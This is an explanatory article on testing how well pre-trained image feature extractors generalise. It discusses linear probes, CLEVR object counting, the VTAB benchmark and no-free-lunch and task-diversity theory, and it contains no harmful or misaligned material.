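# Testing whether a learned feature extractor generalises across data types, with synthetic tasks such as object counting

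## What a feature extractor is and what it means for one to generalise

A feature extractor is a trained neural network whose internal output serves as the input to other tasks. Researchers train the network once on a large collection of data. For each later task, they feed new inputs to the same network and train a much smaller model on the internal output. This is the usual way to build an image classifier when labelled images are scarce, and people do the same with text, sound and sensor data. This approach works only to the extent that what the network learned from one collection is also useful for data of another kind. Researchers check this by testing a single network on many unfamiliar tasks, including artificial ones such as counting the objects in a computer-drawn scene.

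### From an image to a list of numbers

A computer stores an image of five coloured blocks on a grey surface as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the image is 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. In a network that names objects, the last layer produces one score per category. If that layer is removed, the network outputs what the layer before it computed, which is 512 numbers in ResNet-18, a small and popular image network, and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. This list of numbers is the image's representation, and each number in it is a feature.

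The weights come from pre-training, the training done before the network is given any test task. For images, the usual pre-training dataset has been ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The network predicts a category for each photograph, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right category more likely. This repeats over many passes through the photographs. Researchers then test the features on downstream tasks, such as counting blocks, that played no part in pre-training.

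Something still has to turn 512 numbers into the answer "five". The general word for that something is a readout, and the simplest readout is a linear probe. The network stays frozen, so its weights do not change. For each possible count the probe has its own set of weights w and a constant b, and it computes

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

where z₁ to z₅₁₂ are the features of the image. The count with the highest score is the answer. Training on labelled block images sets the w's and b's and nothing else. If the scenes hold between three and ten blocks, there are eight possible answers and 8 × 513 = 4,104 numbers to learn, against about 11.7 million in ResNet-18 itself. A model that small can do little work of its own. If it counts well on new images, the count was already in the features, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Failure is harder to interpret, because the count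 may be absent or may be there in a form that no weighted sum reaches.

A probe needs few labels when the features suit the task. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a linear layer trained on 30 images reached 98.1% accuracy with frozen features from ResNet-18, but only 69.5% with those from a toy network trained on a couple of thousand images. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to see how separable the training categories become from layer to layer, and researchers later used them to compare image networks.

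The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training on the block images and changes the network's own weights along with the new last layer. Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores, but they are harder to interpret because the network can learn an ability during fine-tuning that it didn't learn in pre-training.

Zero-shot use requires no labelled block images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions to match each image with its own caption. To count blocks with CLIP, one writes out the candidate answers ("a photo of three blocks", "a photo of four blocks" and so on). The text network turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the image network does the same for the image. The answer is the phrase whose list points in the direction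 closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues note that this is again a linear classifier, with weights that come from text instead of labelled examples. Another readout attaches a language model to the image network, producing a vision-language model (VLM) that takes an image and a written question and replies in text.

A score from any readout needs a baseline for comparison. The from-scratch baseline is the same network with random starting weights, trained on the block images alone. If an ImageNet network reaches 80% after fine-tuning and the from-scratch network reaches 78%, pre-training added only two points.

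### Three claims in one phrase

"It generalises across data types" can express three different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- Same weights, new domain. A domain is a kind of data within one form, such as photographs, satellite images or drawn shapes. The claim is that a network pre-trained on photographs gives useful features for satellite images or drawn blocks as well.
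- Same weights, new modality. A modality is the form itself: image, sound, text, sensor signal. The claim is that weights learned from photographs help with, say, sound recordings. Since an image network accepts only a grid of pixels, someone must first convert the sound into a grid or train a new input layer, and some of the credit may belong to that step.
- Same method, new training run. The training method (the network design, the learning objective, the settings) also works when one starts again from random weights on sound or text. Nothing learned from photographs carries over.

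DINOv3, a family of image networks from Meta that learn from images without labels, allows an unusually clean comparison of two of these claims. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained one network on web images and another on 493 million satellite images, using the same procedure and settings apart from colour normalisation and training length. They then froze both networks and ran them on the same satellite tests. The web network's results test whether learned weights carry over to a new domain, and the satellite network's results test whether the training method does.

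Both claims held up fairly well, though on different tasks. On six land-classification tasks the web network averaged 81.6% and the satellite network 81.1%, and on six tasks of outlining objects and land cover the web network was again slightly ahead. The web network was worse at estimating the height of trees. On a French dataset its average error was 2.17 metres, against 2.02 for the satellite network, and on images of São Paulo its error was 5.9 metres, against 5.4 for an older satellite specialist. Siméoni and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of training on the right domain for tasks that involve physical measurement, which seems plausible.

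None of this bears on a new modality, because satellite images are still images. The French dataset comes close, since its images have a fourth, infra-red channel that the network had no input for. The team added an input by averaging the weights of the three colour channels. This can be done when the new signal resembles the old one, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for text.

Tests of generalisation also differ in whether they use new labels. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) separates out-of-distribution testing from transfer. Out-of-distribution testing gives a trained classifier new images of the categories it was trained on, usually without any adaptation. Transfer, which includes block counting with a linear probe, allows training data from the new task, and the categories are usually new as well.

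### Why the score on the pre-training dataset settles none of them

A network's ImageNet score is its accuracy on ImageNet photographs that were not used to train it. These come from the same source as the training photographs and have the same 1,000 labels, so the score measures the result of one training run without testing the network on a new domain or modality. It may still predict success on other data well, depending on where those data come from.

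*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) fitted probes to 46 frozen image networks on nine ecology tasks, using images from drones, microscopes and camera traps. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the ecology scores. When two networks both scored above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher score did worse on ecology about 30% of the time. That share is a rough conversion from a rank correlation with a wide confidence interval. The conversion formula is exact only for a different rank correlation, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

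Fang and colleagues got a similar result with fine-tuning, so the weakness isn't limited to linear probes. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and tuned each on six datasets from real applications. On four of the six, among the better networks, a ten-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less on the application. At least one of the applications, grading eye disease, still had room for improvement, since more data and heavier image augmentation raised the score. Earlier work had found steady gains across 12 other datasets, but all 12 consisted of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does.

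Two networks can also score almost the same on ImageNet and very differently on other images. Siméoni and colleagues compared small networks trained on ImageNet-type labels with DINOv3 networks of the same design. At the smallest size, the label-trained network scored 87.3% on ImageNet photographs and the DINOv3 network scored 86.6%. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet categories in styles such as paintings and cartoons, the label-trained network scored 45.0% and the DINOv3 network 73.7%. The DINOv3 network had learned by copying a much larger network, so the labels alone do not explain the gap.

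Counting adds a more specific reason for doubt, because training a network to name objects rewards it for ignoring how many there are. Photographs of one beagle and of four beagles have the same label, "beagle". If a feature that rises with the number of dogs affects the category scores, it causes mistakes, and training weakens it. Radford and colleagues suspected a similar effect with road signs, because ImageNet has a single label for all of them, which could lead a network to discard the differences between signs.

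In the extreme case, the features would preserve only an image's category. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, study a tendency towards this, called neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a category bunch around one point. If the bunching were complete, an image of one beagle and an image of four would have identical features, and no readout could tell them apart. Real networks don't collapse completely, but Harun and colleagues found that layers with stronger collapse gave worse features for new datasets (a correlation of −0.60 in one network).

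In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to report one attribute of images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They then trained linear probes to recover each attribute from the networks' layers. The probes recovered the trained attribute more accurately than they did from an untrained network. They recovered the other two less accurately, though still above chance, and the drop in accuracy was larger in later layers.

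Training that rewards a network for ignoring a property weakens that property in its features without necessarily erasing it. For number, the loss may be small. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of dot patterns to AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and trained a linear classifier on its features to pick the pattern with more dots. The classifier was right 85.4% of the time with ImageNet weights and 84.5% with random ones, so training on object names neither destroyed nor much improved the network's ability to compare quantities on this task. This is limited evidence against the worry that training suppresses number, because picking the pattern with more dots is easier than giving an exact number, and the features came from a middle layer of AlexNet, before the late layers where Hermann and Lampinen saw the most suppression.

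### CLEVR and the counting task

The argument from training rewards gives a reason to expect trouble with counting but doesn't establish how much. Measuring this requires images where the number of objects is certain and few other cues reveal it. The best-known source of such images is CLEVR, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2017) built for a different purpose.

Johnson and colleagues studied visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Models were scoring well on the existing datasets, but there was little evidence that they were reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow, so a model can answer "snow" without examining the ground. The paper compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching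 him. A confound is a property that varies with the label and lets a model answer without the ability being tested.

CLEVR's images and questions are all generated by software. One program creates a random scene of three to ten solids, each a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. No two solids intersect, and each is at least partly visible. The graphics software Blender renders the scene, with small random shifts of the camera and lights. Another program composes questions and computes the answers from the stored description of the scene, discarding some questions to keep the answers balanced. The dataset has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions.

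Control over the scenes also lets researchers build in a confound and test whether a model relies on it. In one variant, the cubes in the training images take four of the colours and the cylinders the other four, and the test images swap the two palettes. The best model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Even without a confound, most models given frozen ImageNet features were only about as accurate on counting questions as a model that never saw the image, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that the features held "little information relevant to counting". They also warned against treating a high CLEVR score as a goal in itself, since a program hand-written around the rules of the CLEVR world might score well but be useless on real photographs.

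The counting task now in wide use drops the questions. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) uses only the images and labels each with its number of objects, as one task in a suite of 19. This is the block-counting example from above. It is a synthetic task because a program generates the data and the label follows exactly from the program's settings. The program sets the number of solids before rendering the image, so nobody has to count them.

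Human labels would be less accurate than generated ones. On CLEVR's counting questions, which often ask about a subset such as the red cubes, the majority answer of three people was right 87% of the time. Counting whole scenes is easier, and the raters Zhai and colleagues hired were 99.0% accurate at it with 20 examples of each class and no instructions. Generated labels match the scene exactly, though they also count objects that are almost entirely hidden behind others.

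Scenes of three to ten objects allow eight answers, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. A model that always gives the most common count can do slightly better if some counts are more frequent than others. Averaging the accuracy over the eight classes removes this advantage, because a constant answer scores 100% on one class and zero on the other seven, which averages to 12.5%.

A generator also lets researchers hold out a range of counts, for instance by training the probe on scenes of three to seven blocks and testing it on eight to ten. The probe must then predict a number by regression, since a classifier trained without any scenes of eight blocks cannot learn when to answer "8". Exact labels cannot remove every confound. Scenes with more blocks also tend to have more coloured pixels, so a probe that responds only to the coloured area would score above 12.5% without counting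 the blocks.

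## What theory says about judging all tasks from a few

People who reuse a feature extractor care about many tasks besides counting blocks, and nobody has collected data for most of them. A set of test tasks is therefore a sample used to represent a larger set, and how far the sample can be trusted depends on which tasks the larger set contains.

### The score a set of tasks tries to estimate

Zhai and colleagues define the ideal quantity as an expected score over tasks:

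Scoreₙ(A) = 𝔼 [ eval_T( A(Dₙ) ) ], with T drawn from P

- T is a task: a source of labelled examples together with a rule for scoring answers.
- P is a probability distribution over tasks. It gives the chance that any particular task is the one a user turns up with.
- Dₙ is a set of n labelled examples of task T.
- A is the learning algorithm, meaning everything that turns labelled examples into a predictor. Here that is the pre-trained network plus the procedure for training a readout. A(Dₙ) is the predictor that comes out.
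- eval_T is the scoring rule, for instance accuracy on new examples of T.
- 𝔼 is the average over tasks, weighted by P.

The result depends heavily on P. Suppose one extractor supports 95% accuracy on naming colours and 15% on counting, while another supports 85% and 65%. If nine users in ten want colours and the rest want counts, the first extractor has the higher average accuracy, at 87% against 83%. If half want counts, the second is ahead, at 75% against 55%. The number of labels matters too, because a baseline trained from scratch may do very badly with a hundred examples but catch up when it has a hundred thousand.

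Nobody can draw tasks from P. Zhai and colleagues describe P informally as the tasks a human can solve from visual input alone, and approximate the average with a fixed list of hand-picked tasks. This makes comparisons steadier, since every extractor faces the same list, but it has drawbacks. A plain average over 19 tasks gives each a weight of about 5%, which isn't based on any survey of users. We also can't calculate the usual margin of error. If the 19 tasks were random draws from P and scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would have a standard error of 15/√19, or about 3.4 points. That calculation doesn't apply to a hand-picked list, because tasks that are awkward to collect had little chance of being included.

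A fixed list of tasks also encourages what Zhai and colleagues call meta-overfitting, where researchers keep the methods that do well on those particular tasks. Their rules forbid pre-training on any of the test tasks, even on the images without labels. This removes the most direct way to overfit, but researchers can still choose between methods by their scores on the tasks.

### If every labelling were equally likely

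Treating all tasks alike does not avoid the problem of choosing P, because every learner then has the same average error on cases it has not seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. A learner tastes six kinds and must predict the other two. Four labellings agree with what it has tasted. Whatever it predicts, it gets both remaining kinds right under one of the four, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average error is one half, as is that of every other learner, including one that ignores the data.

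If all labellings are equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the label of an unseen input. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this to prove the general result that every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs, where k is the number of possible labels. For the eight block counts, that is 7/8, the same as random guessing. The result applies both to a linear probe on a frozen pre-trained extractor and to the same probe on an untrained network, so pre-training gives no advantage on average over all labellings.

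The weak point is the premise that all labellings are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and nearly all the labellings it covers are indistinguishable from coin flips, which no user wants. Dropping the premise means accepting that some tasks are likelier than others. Anyone who calls an extractor general has already accepted this, usually without saying which tasks are likelier. Lattimore and Hutter point to earlier work showing that all algorithms still tie under some uneven distributions, so the likelier tasks also have to be ones that suit the extractor.

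One proposal is that real tasks are more likely to be simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs. As evidence that one kind of model can serve many fields, they rearranged tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and used these to train convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. From how far they could compress the trained networks, they computed guaranteed limits on the error, and these accounted for most of the networks' actual performance. This is a good reason to expect one training method to work on many kinds of data. It doesn't help much in choosing between two sets of frozen features, because "what colour?" and "how many?" are both simple questions, and an extractor can keep the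 information needed to answer one but not the other.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves a sharper result that shows this trade directly. The result applies to kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs and includes linear probes fitted by least squares to frozen features. The learnability of a target is the overlap between the target and what the method predicts after training on it. For the kernel's eigenfunctions, learnability runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned). Over any complete set of orthogonal targets, the learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of labelled examples.

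Suppose there are four images, showing one red object, two red, one blue and two blue. Any way of assigning numbers to them is a weighted sum of four basic patterns: a constant, the colour, the count, and a pattern that separates one red and two blue from two red and one blue. With two labelled images, the total learnability of these patterns is at most 2. If the features record only colour, and the labelled images are one red and one blue, a probe learns the constant and the colour perfectly. Each then has a learnability of 1, which leaves 0 for the count. Another extractor could do better on the count, but only by doing worse on the constant or the colour.

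### Task Priors: putting numbers on the distribution

Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, try to write P down. Their method, Task Priors, starts from the loss of a linear probe, here the mean squared difference between its outputs and the correct labels, with each label coded as a row of zeros and a single one. For N images, the lowest loss a probe can reach is

lowest loss = constant − Tr(GK)/N

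G is an N-by-N table with a 1 wherever two images have the same label and a 0 elsewhere. K is a table of the same size that gives the similarity of each pair of images based on their features. Tr(GK), the trace of the product, is the sum of the numbers we get by multiplying the two tables entry by entry. It equals the total similarity of all same-label pairs, counting each image paired with itself.

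The derivation uses ordinary least squares. The best constant term in the probe centres the data. The best weights reproduce the part of the labels that lies in the span of the features, and the size of that part is Tr(GK). The constant in the loss depends on the labels and not on the features, so for a given labelling, the extractor with the higher agreement has the lower loss.

The exact result holds when K is computed after centring the features and rescaling their independent directions to equal size. The experiments use centred cosine similarity instead, so the link to probe loss is approximate. The result also concerns only the loss on the images used to fit the probe. With 512 features and 300 images, a probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly, in which case all extractors tie.

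The next step turns agreement into probability. Patel and Balestriero take K from a reference extractor and set

probability of G ∝ exp( Tr(GK) / T )

A labelling is likely if it gives the same label to images that the reference extractor represents as similar. A low temperature T concentrates the probability on the labellings that best match these similarities, and a high T brings the distribution closer to uniform.

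Because Tr(GK) is a sum over pairs, the exponential splits into one factor per pair, and each entry of G becomes an independent coin flip that comes up 1 with probability σ(Kᵢⱼ/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Now let M be the similarity table of the extractor being judged. Its agreement with a random task, Tr(MG), has

mean = Σ Mᵢⱼ σ(Kᵢⱼ/T)

variance = Σ Mᵢⱼ² σ(Kᵢⱼ/T) (1 − σ(Kᵢⱼ/T))

with both sums over all pairs. No probe needs training. For 8,192 images, each sum has about 67 million terms, which is quick work for a modern computer.

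Most tables produced by the coin flips match no labelling. For example, a table may have image 1 sharing a label with image 2, and 2 with 3, while 1 and 3 differ. For four images there are 65,536 possible tables but only 15 ways of sorting the images into classes. Drawing valid labellings from the prior is much harder, so Patel and Balestriero use an approximate sampler that labels the images one at a time, favouring the class whose earlier members are most similar to the new image.

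The four images above show how the prior behaves. If the reference extractor captures only colour, K is +1 for two images of the same colour and −1 otherwise.

| Images | 1 red | 2 red | 1 blue | 2 blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 red | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 blue | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 blue | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Labelling by colour selects the eight entries in the top-left and bottom-right blocks, all +1, so Tr(GK) = 8. Labelling by count selects the four diagonal entries (+1 each) and the four that pair a red image with the blue image of the same count (−1 each), so Tr(GK) = 0. At T = 2 the colour labelling is e⁸ᐟ² = e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable as the count labelling. Among the eight ways of sorting the images into at most two classes, colour has a probability of about 80% and count about 1.5%.

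Under the closed formula at T = 2, an extractor that encodes only colour has a mean agreement of 1.96, while one that ignores colour but perfectly separates one object from two has a mean of exactly 0. A prior built from existing features gives less weight to the tasks those features miss, so it also gives less credit to any new extractor that would handle those tasks well.

Patel and Balestriero built the prior from EfficientNet-B5, an image network, and used images from mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. They compared 33 pre-trained networks by training linear probes on two-class labellings drawn from the prior. The closed-form mean and variance correlated with the mean and variance of probe accuracy, though not perfectly, and networks with a better average also tended to vary less between tasks. This supports using the formulas as a substitute for probes that takes less compute, but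 it doesn't show that the prior resembles the tasks users want, because the probes' labels also came from the prior. An EfficientNet also scored best in the closed-form comparison, ahead of more modern designs. Part of its lead may come from the prior being built with a network of the same family, since the appendix reports that a network's mean is generally higher when the prior uses that network's own similarities.

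The best reply is that the method can use more than one K. Multiplying two priors gives the prior for the sum of their similarity tables, so extractors with different strengths can be combined. If we add a second table to the colour table, with +1 for equal counts and −1 otherwise, the colour and count labellings both have Tr(GK) = 8. This works, but whoever supplies the second table must already know that counting matters, just as the author of a test suite does when adding a counting task by hand.

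K can also be built without a trained reference network. Patel and Balestriero suggest linking altered copies of the same image, as many label-free training methods do. But if the alterations include cropping, a crop can remove a block from the frame, so this prior would also disfavour counting.

Raising T helps less than it seems to, because it makes every arbitrary labelling more likely along with the count labelling. At T = 8, the colour labelling is only 2.7 times as likely as the count labelling, whose share rises to about 9%. As T keeps increasing, the probabilities approach the uniform distribution, under which no extractor outperforms another.

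### A theorem on task diversity

Another approach leaves P alone and looks for conditions under which good results on a few tasks guarantee good results on the rest. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give one. An algorithm learns features from t pre-training tasks with s examples each, then fits a readout to a new task with n examples. Up to constants and logarithms, its extra loss on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most

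(1/ν) · √( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (s·t) ) + √( C(F) / n )

H is the set of feature extractors the algorithm can choose from, F is the set of readouts, and C measures how complex each set is. The first term accounts for the error from imperfect features and shrinks as pre-training data grow. The second accounts for the error from fitting the readout. In the linear case, the second term is √(r/n) for r features, compared with √(d/n) for learning directly from d input numbers. With 512 features and 150,528 pixel values, learning directly from the pixels would need about 290 times as many labels to get the same bound.

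Everything then depends on ν, the task diversity. Call an extractor's shortfall on a task the extra loss that remains even with the best readout. The tasks have diversity ν if, for every extractor in H,

shortfall on the worst new task ≤ (average shortfall on the t tasks) / ν

plus a small allowance. The inequality doesn't mention how anyone trained the extractor, so the t tasks can just as well be a test suite. It is then exactly a licence to judge all tasks from a few.

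For linear readouts, each task is a list of weights on the true features, and ν reflects how evenly those lists cover the feature space. Suppose the features are colour and count, and there are 100 tasks. If all of them depend on colour alone, ν is 0 and there is no guarantee. If 99 depend on colour and one on count, ν is about 0.01, and an average shortfall of 0.001 could come entirely from a shortfall of 0.1 on the counting task. An even split gives ν = 0.5. Adding a suite's first counting task may therefore raise ν much more than adding a tenth dataset of bird photographs would.

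The theorem assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, which is false for a suite that mixes photographs, satellite images and drawn blocks. It also assumes that one set of true features lies within H and serves every task exactly, which nobody can check for real images. And ν depends on the new tasks as well as the old, so it is unknown for tasks nobody has collected.

*Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removes the first assumption. In its version, 1/ν is at most the product of two numbers, one for how well the old tasks' readouts cover the new one and the other for how well the old inputs cover the new inputs. Results on the old tasks are in general uninformative if the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones at all, even when the readouts are identical. Transfer also generally fails if the new readout lies outside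 the span of the old ones, even when the inputs match. The paper shows how to estimate ν for a given extractor from data, but this requires labelled examples of the new task.

Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, relaxes the requirement that tasks share exactly the same features, for economists who use image and text features as control variables. The features need only be approximately right for both tasks, but a version of the span condition must still hold. In simulations with a true effect of 0.5, estimates centred near that value when pre-training carried a strong signal about what the new task needed, and were noticeably biased when the signal was weak. Shimizu also offers a practical test that compares estimates from several extractors trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Significant disagreement is evidence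 against transfer, while agreement is weaker evidence for it, because extractors that all learned to ignore the count would also agree.

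## Scoring one network on many datasets

The theorem on task diversity implies that good results on a set of tasks are weak evidence of abilities that none of those tasks need. Zhai and colleagues built the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a suite of 19 tasks, in 2019 to cover as many visual abilities as possible. Much of the later debate over such suites is about how much the average score depends on the choice of tasks.

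### VTAB's tasks and rules

The natural group has seven tasks, which involve recognising cat and dog breeds, kinds of flower, textures, scenes, house numbers and general objects in photographs from ordinary cameras. The specialised group has four tasks on images from special equipment: two use satellite or aerial views, one uses microscope scans of lymph nodes and one uses images of retinas. The structured group has the remaining eight tasks, which involve working out how a scene is arranged.

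| Structured task | Images | What the network must report | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR counting | rendered solids | number of objects | 8 |
| CLEVR distance | rendered solids | distance to the nearest object | 6 |
| dSprites position | one drawn black-and-white shape | horizontal position of the shape | 16 |
| dSprites orientation | one drawn black-and-white shape | rotation of the shape | 16 |
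| SmallNORB azimuth | photographs of toys | direction the toy faces | 18 |
| SmallNORB elevation | photographs of toys | height angle of the camera | 9 |
| DMLab | frames from a 3D maze game | distance to an object, and whether it brings a reward or a penalty | 6 |
| KITTI distance | frames from a camera on a car | distance to the nearest vehicle | 4 |

Five of these tasks use computer-generated images. The images of toys and road scenes are photographs, so not all structured tasks are synthetic.

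Zhai and colleagues turned every task into classification, sorting distances and angles into bins, so that one training program could run all 19. Accuracy on these tasks ignores the size of a mistake, so for a scene of five blocks, "six" and "ten" are equally wrong. This seems to have mattered little for comparing methods, because they ranked in nearly the same order under a measure that penalises larger errors more heavily.

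Each task comes with 1,000 labelled images, 800 for training and 200 for choosing training settings. The limit is low because pre-training is supposed to reduce the need for labels. Researchers may use any readout and pre-train on any data except the test tasks. They may tune the training settings separately for each task, but they must try the same list of settings for all 19. Otherwise, someone who knew that a task involved counting could build that knowledge into the training.

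Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned with two such lists of settings. The light sweep tries four combinations per task (two learning rates and two training lengths). The heavy sweep tries 100 random combinations, which also vary the optimiser, image resolution, cropping and several other settings. In the light sweep, they chose among the four combinations using each dataset's regular validation set, which is usually much larger than 200 images, so those scores relied on more labels than the rules suggest. They describe this as somewhat unrealistic but less noisy.

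The human raters who counted blocks almost perfectly also tried five of the other tasks. They scored 86.5% on satellite images but only 49.0% on a simplified maze task with three possible distances, where guessing gives 33.3%. A network's failure on the maze task is therefore weak evidence of a gap between networks and people.

### What the 2019 study found

The study compared 17 ways of pre-training on ImageNet with a baseline trained from scratch. All the networks were about the size of ResNet-50, so the scores are now of historical interest, but how the methods' strengths varied between groups of tasks is still instructive.

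Supervised pre-training uses the ImageNet labels, while self-supervised pre-training generates its own. In the rotation task, for example, a program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. The table gives light-sweep accuracy with 1,000 labels, averaging the published scores within each group.

| Pre-training | Natural (7 tasks) | Specialised (4) | Structured (8) | All 19 |
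|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 26.9% | 65.8% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Rotation task only | 53.3% | 78.6% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet labels | 72.6% | 82.2% | 51.1% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet labels and rotation task | 73.1% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 67.5% |

The ImageNet labels added 46 points on the natural tasks, 16 on the specialised ones and only 7.5 on the structured ones. On the structured tasks, the network trained without labels did better than the one trained on 1.28 million labels. Zhai and colleagues conclude that supervised training makes a network insensitive to features that structured tasks need. This fits the argument that keeping track of how many objects there are doesn't help a network trained to name them.

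The heavy sweep changed the results more than one might expect from a change in tuning. The scores below are for CLEVR counting with 1,000 labels.

| Pre-training | Light sweep | Heavy sweep |
|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 38.5% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 41.8% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet labels and rotation task | 48.2% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet labels and exemplar task | 47.1% | 96.4% |

The exemplar task, also self-supervised, trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph. Better tuning added 27 to 49 points, while methods in the light sweep differed by at most about 10. A low counting score in the light sweep therefore reflects the four settings as much as the features.

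The two self-supervised tasks are quite different, yet both raised counting accuracy to about 96%, so a lucky draw in the random search is unlikely to explain the gap to 78.8%. The size of the gap is less certain, because it was only about six points in the light sweep. The gain did not extend to the other CLEVR task, distance, where adding the rotation task left the supervised network's accuracy almost unchanged (58.1% against 58.3%) and adding the exemplar task lowered it slightly.

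Tuning helped the from-scratch network most. Its average over all 19 tasks rose from 42.1% to 59.2%, while the average of the supervised network, which started from ImageNet weights, rose from 65.6% to 71.2%. This removed about half of the apparent advantage of supervised pre-training. On two structured tasks, the advantage disappeared. The from-scratch network scored 59.2% against 58.3% on CLEVR distance, and 79.1% against 57.8% on SmallNORB elevation, where the task is to predict the camera's angle. Zhai and colleagues infer that even the best ImageNet features fail to capture this kind of information.

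All of these scores come from fine-tuning, so the networks may have learned to count from the 1,000 labelled scenes. When Zhai and colleagues froze the networks and trained linear probes, scores were much lower and the ranking of some methods changed.

Zhai and colleagues also ran every method with all the available labels. CLEVR has 70,000 training scenes in this version, and with all of them the from-scratch network counted correctly 99.8% of the time. Every pre-trained network in the heavy sweep scored 99.9% or 100.0%, so the task no longer distinguished the methods. The from-scratch and supervised networks also scored within five points of each other on seven of the eight structured tasks. The exception, KITTI distance, has only 5,711 training images. A counting task can therefore show the value of pre-training only when labels are scarce. With 1,000 labels, the best pre-trained networks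 came within about three and a half points of the from-scratch network's score with 70,000.

### Whether the ranking depends on the tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that a method can look superior because the tasks in the accepted benchmarks happen to suit it. In one case study, they tested how well the ranking of 32 models on part of the VTAB suite matched their ranking on all of it. The models differed in design, size and pre-training data.

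Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It looks at every pair of models and compares the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that change order between the rankings is (1 − τ)/2. The structured group had a correlation of about 0.7 with the full VTAB score, so roughly 15% of pairs changed order, or about 74 of the 496 pairs among 32 models. For single tasks, the correlation with the full score averaged about 0.60, so about a fifth of pairs changed order on average, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. These correlations are slightly inflated because the full score includes the tasks being compared with it, and the structured group supplies eight of the 19.

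Each of the three groups had a different winner. The 19 single tasks had 12 different winners, and the 171 possible pairs of tasks had 20.

CLEVR distance was one of the tasks with a negative correlation, perhaps because it depends on where things are. A network has to record this to rebuild an image, but rarely to name an object. In the 2019 scores, a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, was among the worst methods overall, averaging 37.5%, below even the from-scratch baseline. But it beat the supervised network on CLEVR distance, 60.7% to 52.5%, and on dSprites position, 91.4% to 81.0%.

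Two years earlier, Zhai and colleagues had found their ranking largely stable when they compared the plain average with seven alternatives. Some alternatives reweight the tasks, for instance by giving the three groups equal weight or by counting tasks that share images as one task. Others use the geometric mean, or convert scores to ranks before averaging. Every alternative had a Kendall correlation above 0.87 with the plain average. With 18 methods, and therefore 153 pairs, a correlation of 0.87 means that about ten pairs swap order.

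The two results are compatible, partly because the studies changed different things. Zhai and colleagues varied how to combine all 19 tasks, while Dehghani and colleagues dropped some tasks, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. Reweighting that keeps all the tasks cannot make a method's score depend only on its best group.

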